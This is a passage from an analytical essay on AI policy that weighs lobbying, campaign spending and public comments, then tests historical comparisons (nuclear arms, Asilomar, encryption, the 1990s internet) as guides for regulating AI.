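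Some filers also disguise, or at least soften, their position. Creative Artists Agency, a Hollywood talent agency, and the Human Consent Foundation filed a brief, joined by the actor Cate Blanchett, that advocated no outcome. But their lawyers argued that licences for AI training are workable, which, as Hendrix notes, helps the plaintiffs.

Signatories may not be independent of one another. Technology companies fund the Chamber of Progress, so its signature partly repeats theirs. Andreessen Horowitz signed the July letter, as did Mistral, Replit and Black Forest Labs, three companies it has invested in. They may well agree with their investor, and they would benefit from open models anyway, but the list represents fewer separate judgements than its length suggests. Outsiders can't see who declined to sign or who signed as a favour to a supplier. Because every signatory endorses the same text,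 the list also doesn't show which arguments matter to each of them.

### Comments, lobbying and campaign money

Public comments on proposed rules are more useful because each commenter writes separately. The best recent study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026), collected 2,664 comments on 40 potential AI regulations and recorded what kinds of evidence each commenter supplied. It compared comments of the same length, so that a large company's submission didn't look better informed only because it was long. Businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters. Governments, universities and civil society groups supplied significantly more research and legal sources.

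This fits poorly with a common version of the interest account, in which companies capture regulators by knowing more than the regulators do. Tran and colleagues conclude that companies cannot easily achieve that kind of capture through comments alone. But they measured evidence rather than influence. A company that can meet officials in private may leave its best material out of the public file, and a comment full of citations can still come from an interested party.

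Tallies of consultation comments need care, because the share on each side depends partly on who heard about the consultation. When the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency asked about open weights in February 2024, it received 332 comments, according to *Position Paper* (2024). In July it came out in favour of openness but recommended that the government prepare for risks. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compares AI consultations in three countries and finds that the mix of respondents varied significantly. In Australia, individuals sent 36% of the responses, firms 24% and non-profits 14%. The differences between countries partly reflected how each government had asked for views.

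Policymakers may not address an issue even when they receive many comments. The White House received more than 10,000 comments on its 2025 AI Action Plan. OpenAI asked the administration to preserve models' "ability to learn from copyrighted material", and Google made a similar request. The plan didn't mention copyright, though Trump gave his opinion on the issue in the accompanying speech.

OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024, while Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000 over the same period. Lobbyists must name the issues and bills they worked on in their disclosure forms, but they don't have to say which side they took. Someone reading only the forms would see both companies paying for the same kind of work and could easily take them for allies.

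Campaign spending is more revealing because it is more expensive and usually has a target. The cryptocurrency industry provided the model in 2024, when its main political fund, Fairshake, spent more than $130 million on congressional races, including about $40 million to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of the industry. The advertisements seldom mentioned cryptocurrency. They didn't need to persuade voters about it, because their purpose was to show other politicians the risk of opposing the industry.

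In August 2025 AI investors and executives launched a similar fund, Leading the Future, with one of Fairshake's advisers among its leaders. Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz, which also funded Fairshake, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It raised $125 million in its first months to support candidates who favour light national rules over state ones. Brockman separately gave $26 million to Trump's main political fund, according to Forlini. Meta set up its own funds for state elections. These donations are good evidence of how much the donors care about regulation but weaker evidence of why, because someone who sincerely believes that state laws will cripple American AI would make the same donations as someone who only wants to protect an investment.

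Both sides of the debate have funders. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. One of its leaders is Brad Carson, a former congressman who told the Senate the next month that preemption would repeat the mistake of Section 230. His other organisation, Americans for Responsible Innovation, opposed preemption before the gift, which suggests that Anthropic chose Carson because of his views. Only a disagreement over a rule that Carson wants and Anthropic would find expensive would show whether the money influences him.

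## What historians and legal scholars conclude about borrowed comparisons

People can cite history, or join a coalition, for reasons they don't state. A company may compare open weights with Linux because the comparison convinced its executives, or because they expect it to convince Congress. Historians and political scientists have argued for decades about which of these motives explains such comparisons, mostly by studying how American presidents went to war.

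### How comparisons misled presidents

Richard Neustadt, a political scientist who had advised presidents, and Ernest May, a historian, taught a course at Harvard for legislators, ambassadors and military officers. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, their students knew surprisingly little history but constantly cited it to support decisions they already thought right. In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Neustadt and May examined good and bad decisions, mostly from after 1945, and suggested how officials could make better use of the past.

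Neustadt and May examine Harry Truman's war in Korea. A few months before North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, the National Security Council, with Truman in the chair, had accepted military advice that Korea had little strategic value. After the invasion, Truman thought of the 1930s, when the League of Nations let Japan, Italy and Germany seize territory, and he sent troops. Neustadt and May support that decision but object that Truman then went beyond his own comparison. The League had failed to push invaders back, so the lesson was to restore the border and stop there. Truman ordered the army on into North Korea, China entered the war, and Chinese troops drove the Americans back.

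The Carter administration made a different mistake in 1979, when officials learned that Soviet troops were in Cuba and treated them as a new provocation. The troops had almost certainly been there since 1962, but nobody had asked when they arrived. The dispute helped defeat an arms treaty.

Neustadt and May suggest a short exercise for anyone who is about to act on a comparison:

1. Separate what is known from what is unclear, and both from what people merely presume.
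2. List the likenesses and the differences between the old case and the new one.
3. Ask how the issue began and developed. They put this as a maxim, which is to ask "What's the story?" before "What's the problem?"

Comparing likenesses and differences, as Neustadt and May advise, only helps people who want to find something out. In 1965, while Lyndon Johnson was deciding whether to take over the war in Vietnam, his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, made such a comparison to win an argument. He sent Johnson a nine-page memo on whether France's defeat there in 1954 was a useful comparison, and found many differences and almost no likenesses. Bundy wrote that France had fought for a colony, with half a million troops and an unstable government at home, whereas the United States was helping an independent country on a small scale with its voters' support. Neustadt and May reply that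 he chose the wrong year. France's commitment had also been small in 1950, and by 1968 the United States was in much the same position as France in 1954.

Yuen Foong Khong (1992), in *Analogies at War*, studied the same decisions through official records and interviews. He argues that leaders use analogies to work out what kind of situation they face, how much is at stake, and which options are likely to succeed, not only to justify what they have already decided. In Khong's view, the Korean War analogy shaped the Vietnam decisions most, and it explains why Johnson intervened but did so gradually. Johnson's advisers remembered that force had saved South Korea, but also that China had entered the war when American troops approached its border. George Ball, the under-secretary of state, concluded from the same war that the United States should not fight another long, limited one.

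Brändström, Bynander and ’t Hart (2004) distinguish "cognitive" explanations, in which policymakers draw on the past to understand their situation, from "political" ones, in which they use it opportunistically to win support. Khong could test which explanation fit because he had private memos to compare with public speeches. Researchers have almost no such private records for AI. Lawsuits reveal some company emails, but historians may wait decades to learn how executives discussed the open-source comparison before they signed the July letter.

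Other scholars worry most about people who rely on one comparison. Alexander George, a political scientist at Stanford, calls lessons from a single case dangerous. Jeffrey Record examines two comparisons that dominated American debates about war. People who remembered Munich, where Britain and France gave Hitler part of Czechoslovakia in 1938, usually favoured force, while those who remembered Vietnam usually opposed it. Their choice of comparison settled the question before they had looked at the new case. Thierer and Carson use Section 230 in much the same way in AI policy, each to reach the conclusion they want.

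### How the remembered fights differ from the record

Historians and anthropologists have also studied the technology fights themselves, and they find that campaigners remember them selectively. In *Two Bits* (2008), the anthropologist Christopher Kelty traces the GPL to a quarrel over code, although people usually describe free software as a principle that Richard Stallman turned into a licence. James Gosling, a graduate student, had written a version of Emacs, the text editor Stallman invented, and shared it freely before selling it to a company called UniPress. Stallman used some of Gosling's code in a new version, believing he had permission, and replaced it when UniPress objected. The quarrel showed programmers that shared code could become someone's property.

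The slogan "code is speech" is also newer than many people think. Gabriella Coleman, another anthropologist, spent several years among free software developers, including those who build Debian, and found that programmers rarely connected source code with free speech before the 1990s (*Coding Freedom*, 2013). Many learned to do so while protesting against the ban on breaking digital locks. In 2001 the FBI arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer whose software removed the locks from electronic books, and developers marched for his release. One programmer rewrote the DVD program from the Corley case as a long series of haiku, to show that a judge could not ban the program without banning a poem. Coleman also found that many developers denied having any politics beyond software freedom, so anyone who claims the movement's support for a position on AI is probably claiming more than its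 members agreed on.

Fred Turner's *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* (2006) is about Stewart Brand, who said that "information wants to be free," and the writers around him. In the 1960s many young Americans saw computers as machines for armies and bureaucracies. Brand's circle, which later included the founders of *Wired* magazine, taught the public to see computers as tools of personal liberation. Turner shows that the informal, cooperative style the circle admired had developed in military research laboratories. By the mid-1990s *Wired* was giving favorable coverage to Newt Gingrich and other politicians who wanted to deregulate telecommunications. The belief that the internet was naturally free and that government did not belong there came partly from these writers.

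In *Crypto Wars* (2020), Craig Jarvis starts his history of the encryption fight decades before the Clipper Chip and concludes that neither side has clearly won. Campaigners are usually less cautious when they cite the end of export controls in 2000.

Some lessons still hold after these corrections. The GPL works equally well whether it came from a principle or a quarrel, and weak export-grade encryption did harm regardless of who won the fight. The corrections matter when an argument depends on who acted and why, as when companies present themselves as heirs to the programmers of the 1980s or say that the internet developed without the state.

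### Fifty-five comparisons for AI

Matthijs Maas's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, collects 55 comparisons and describes what each leads policymakers to notice. People compare AI to a brain, an alien, a slave, a toxin, electricity and a nuclear weapon. Those who call it a product think of product safety rules, while those who call it a weapon think of arms control.

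Maas argues that comparisons affect a technology at every stage, starting with its invention. Engineers kept working on electric cars after General Motors cancelled an early model, partly because people had begun to call the cars "computers on wheels". Comparisons also influence which scholars study a technology and which of its dangers politicians hear about. Campaigners got blinding lasers and landmines banned by describing the injuries these weapons cause, but the same approach has worked less well against "killer robots". Once officials take up an issue, comparisons affect which institutions handle it. The American military described the internet as "cyberspace", a place of conflict like land, sea, air and space, which helped to justify a new Cyber Command.

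Legislatures and courts are the last places where comparisons matter, and people there fight over them openly. Artists who sued the makers of image generators called the systems "sophisticated collage tools" that store compressed copies of their pictures. Defenders compare the systems to an inspector who measures every picture and keeps only the measurements. Judges who accept the artists' description are more likely to find infringement.

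The strength of these effects is less clear. In a 2011 experiment that Maas cites, people who read about crime described as a "beast" were more likely to favour tougher policing than people who read about it as a "virus". But most people in both groups favoured it, so the wording changed only the size of the majority.

Maas doesn't want people to stop using metaphors, and he thinks a metaphor can't strictly be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. Neustadt and May clearly think a comparison can be wrong. Maas is probably discussing a different kind of comparison than they are. Nobody can refute the statement that AI is like a brain, but historians can check whether light regulation caused the internet's growth.

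Kaminski and Jones, law professors who want lawmakers to decide what they value before classifying AI, show in *Constructing AI Speech* (2024) that each area of law describes a chatbot differently. Free speech lawyers struggle with it because it speaks without human intentions. Consumer protection officials and safety regulators do not, because they ask whether the product misleads or injures people.

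Legislators can follow Kaminski and Jones's advice more easily than judges can. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer distinguished precedent, which binds even a judge who thinks it mistaken, from analogy, which people choose because it seems helpful. Federal judges in Ohio have to follow the *Junger* ruling that source code can be speech. Congress does not have to treat AI as it treated the internet, so members who cite the 1990s should explain to the public why they chose that comparison.

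### Whether a comparison has to be close

Vermeer compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering because influential people were already proposing to copy how governments or scientists had handled them. He looked at how dangerous each one is, whether it has military uses, how hard it is to enter the field, and whether anyone can control its physical parts.

AI researchers cite genetic engineering when they ask for a pause. In the early 1970s scientists learned to combine DNA from different organisms and worried that altered microbes might cause cancer. They voluntarily stopped certain experiments, and in 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed on restrictions under which the work could resume. Vermeer thinks this succeeded because a small community agreed on a narrow question of safety. Agreement was weaker by 2018, when a Chinese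 scientist announced the first gene-edited babies. He went to prison, but many leading researchers objected when others called for a worldwide moratorium on such births. In 2023 an open letter asked AI developers to pause, and even many of its signatories ignored it.

Vermeer concludes that the right governance model depends on how AI turns out. If AI is dangerous, expensive to develop and dependent on equipment that inspectors can monitor, governments could borrow from nuclear controls. If it is dangerous but cheap to develop, they would do better to build agreement among researchers, as at Asilomar. If it poses minimal risk, they could mostly leave it to private bodies, as they did with the internet. This approach is sensible, but a single AI model can fit more than one of these cases, since a leading model is expensive to train but cheap to copy once its weights are published.

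Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, defends comparisons that don't fit closely. She reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to make recommendations about AI. Critics often reply that AI is software with thousands of uses, that private companies build it, and that no event like the bombing of Hiroshima has made the world agree about its risks. Hatz accepts these differences but finds that the authors mostly use nuclear history in ways that can survive them:

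- It supplies concepts. One group of authors adapts mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rival powers hold back from a dash for dominance because each could sabotage the other's AI facilities.
- It supplies warnings. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve America's lead. Soviet spies also penetrated the Manhattan Project, so AI developers shouldn't count on secrecy to buy time for safety work.
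- It makes bold ideas respectable. Serious people once proposed that nations hand their most dangerous technology to an international body, so it is less strange to propose the same for computing power.

The best example of a comparison that is useful because it fits poorly is the proposal for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Many of the works Hatz reviewed conclude that inspectors can't track software as they track uranium. Several therefore focus on chips, which are physical and come from few suppliers. The encryption comparison can help in the same way, because asking why it fails for hosted models draws attention to the company that runs the servers.

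Hatz's sample probably makes the analogy look more useful than it is, though. She left out works that didn't engage closely with a nuclear case or made no recommendations for AI, so authors who dismissed the comparison in a few lines would not appear. And if a comparison counts as useful whenever it shows what won't work, almost any comparison would qualify. Some of the researchers she reviewed are more cautious, pointing out that the atomic age happened only once and that nobody can know what different choices would have led to.

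### The dispute over California's report

When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of scholars what California should do instead. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) relied heavily on history. They argue that officials can't always wait for a disaster before acting, since nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know what it would do. Where AI has caused little measurable harm so far, they recommend that officials use past cases, simulations and tests.

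Two of the main cases that Bommasani and colleagues discuss concern secrecy. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while the companies paid to spread doubt about it. ExxonMobil's researchers projected global warming with an accuracy of 63% to 83% while the company publicly called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that AI companies should publish what they know about risks and that outsiders should check it. They say they are not accusing AI companies of the same motives.

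The third main case is the internet, which started the argument. Bommasani and colleagues say that early designers built the network for a small, trusted community and locked in weaknesses that later generations couldn't remove. They cite a 1976 article that documented 339 computer crimes from 1974, with an average loss of $544,000. They then describe the worm that graduate student Robert Tappan Morris released in 1988, which infected 5% to 10% of the machines on the internet within a day. In their view, officials had missed an opportunity to secure the network.

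Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance, reviewed the March 2025 draft for the Internet Governance Project and called this part "Really Bad History". He argues there was no such opportunity. In the mid-1970s the Bell telephone monopoly was intact, personal computers barely existed, and nobody intended the research network to become a public medium. The 1976 article blamed the complexity of operating systems, not the internet. Mueller thinks people can anticipate a technology's effects at most three or four years ahead. He also thinks early regulation would have served those already in power. Telephone companies would have protected their revenue, authoritarian governments would have kept out unwanted information, and copyright owners might have halted file transfers. As evidence he cites OSI, a set of government-backed networking standards that lost to the internet's own.

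Mueller is right about the 1976 article, and the worm also supports his argument. It spread through faults in programs on the connected computers and by guessing weak passwords, so a more secure network protocol would not have stopped it. But he makes the early network sound less understood than it was. Vermeer dates the internet's birth to 1974, when the design of its basic protocols appeared, and says its developers worried about privacy and security almost from the start. They largely failed to foresee dangers to human safety or to the nation. Someone in 1975 could have asked for better security, but a regulator probably would not have known what to require.

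Vermeer thinks the internet illustrates a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. People can easily change a young technology but can't yet see its effects, and by the time they can, changing it has become difficult. He suggests that a different design for the internet's address system might have made censorship harder, but he declines to say whether more government control would have been better overall.

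Bommasani and colleagues kept both the missed-opportunity claim and the 1976 article in their final version that June. They put the cost of the mistake at "millions of dollars annually", but their next sentence puts consumers' losses at 0.9% to 4.1% of GDP, which would be hundreds of billions. Neither figure measures how much an earlier rule would have saved. Mueller's alternative history is no easier to prove. OSI shows that a government-backed standard can fail, but the protocols that beat it also came out of a government programme.

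The dispute affects the report's recommendations less than its tone suggests. Bommasani and colleagues propose publishing safety information, protecting whistleblowers, letting outsiders test models and reporting incidents. These proposals follow more directly from the tobacco and energy cases, which Mueller doesn't discuss, and he welcomes legal protection for outside testers.

### Testing the lesson of the 1990s

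Opponents of new AI rules often argue that light regulation made the internet succeed in the 1990s and that AI should be regulated lightly too. Thierer makes a version of this argument when he says Congress let digital technology be "born free." Neustadt and May's exercise suits this claim well because most of the record is public.

#### What is known

The Clinton administration's *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, published on 1 July 1997, called for the private sector to lead and for any necessary rules to be "predictable, minimalist, consistent and simple". In October 1998 Congress passed the Internet Tax Freedom Act, sponsored by Cox and Wyden, who also wrote Section 230. The Act barred states for three years from imposing new taxes on internet access or discriminatory taxes on online trade. Supporters of the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate removed by 99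 votes to 1, cited the Act as a model. Internet access did grow fast, from 18% of American households in 1997 to 41.5% in 2000, according to the Census Bureau.

But the boom began before either measure. Amazon and eBay were both in business by 1995. The government had paid for the early network. The National Science Foundation, which ran the main backbone, had encouraged private networks and commercial customers before handing that role to industry in 1995. Federal rules also required the big telephone companies to carry independent data services on fair terms, so a small internet provider could reach customers over its larger rivals' wires.

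In the 1990s, websites had light rules, but telephone companies and encryption firms did not. The 1997 framework promoted encryption products with spare keys, and export controls on encryption were still in force. In 1998 Congress passed both the ban on breaking digital locks and a law on children's privacy.

#### What is unclear

Nobody has settled how much light rules contributed to Silicon Valley's success. The law professor Anupam Chander argued in *How Law Made Silicon Valley* (2014) that they explain a great deal, because American judges and legislators protected internet companies from copyright, liability and privacy claims that would have hurt them in Europe or Asia. But Norway and Sweden had stricter privacy laws, and the International Telecommunication Union estimates that about 52% of Norwegians and 46% of Swedes were using the internet in 2000, compared with 43% of Americans.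 Strict rules didn't keep people offline, but they may have made it harder to build a company like Google. America also had more venture capital and a much larger single market, which makes the effect of its rules difficult to isolate.

The effect of the tax law is a little clearer. The economist Austan Goolsbee estimated in 2000 that applying existing sales taxes to online shopping might reduce the number of online buyers by up to 24%, so tax did matter. But the 1998 Act never exempted online purchases from ordinary sales tax. Many online shops avoided collecting it because the Supreme Court had ruled in a 1992 mail-order case that a state could not make a seller collect tax without a physical presence there.

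#### What people presume

The claim measures success by growth, but the parents in Carson's testimony, whose children were reached by online predators, would use a different standard. The claim also assumes that a temporary policy will either end or do no harm if it continues. Congress repeatedly extended the three-year tax moratorium and made it permanent in 2016. This suggests that the three-year limit in the June 2026 House draft on state AI laws offers less protection than it appears to.

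#### Likenesses and differences

| Point | The internet in the late 1990s | AI in 2026 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reach | Companies served customers in every state | The same | Alike |
| Official attitude | The government praised light rules while restricting encryption exports | The government praises light rules but ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners | Alike |
| Foreseen dangers | Few people thought it threatened lives | Developers themselves warn that models could help make weapons | Different |
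| Who benefits from light rules | Mostly new companies facing powerful telephone firms and retailers | New companies, but also some of the most valuable firms in the world | Different |
| Shared infrastructure | Telephone companies had to carry their rivals' traffic | Owners of computing power mostly choose their customers | Different |
| What states give up | Certain taxes | Some laws on safety and liability | Different |

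The difference in what states give up matters most for current bills. In its March 2026 legislative framework, the White House advised Congress against creating a new AI regulator, which resembles the approach of 1997. The tax moratorium left state liability laws alone, so it is no precedent for the framework's proposed limit on developers' liability under state law. Section 230 is a much closer precedent, so defenders of the limit have to answer Carson's complaints about what that law did to injured families.

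George's advice to look at more than one case also helps here, because the tobacco history in California's report includes a federal law that displaced state laws. South Dakota legislators proposed that cigarette packets carry a skull and crossbones. Tobacco companies lobbied for a single mild sentence instead, and Congress required one on every packet. The national rule ended the prospect of fifty different labels but gave smokers less information than some states wanted.

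The lesson of the 1990s applies to fewer cases than its supporters suggest. It gives some support to letting companies experiment freely where failures would be small and correctable, which is roughly Vermeer's view that the internet's model suits AI that poses minimal risk. It gives little support to light rules for a model that might help someone make a virus, because hardly anyone in 1997 was making decisions about that kind of risk.

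Mueller would reject this way of dividing AI. He wants rules for particular uses, such as flight control, and saw no evidence in 2025 that the most advanced models had changed much in areas like cyberattacks. Anthropic's results with Mythos have since made that argument much weaker, though his warning about regulators' foresight may still be right.
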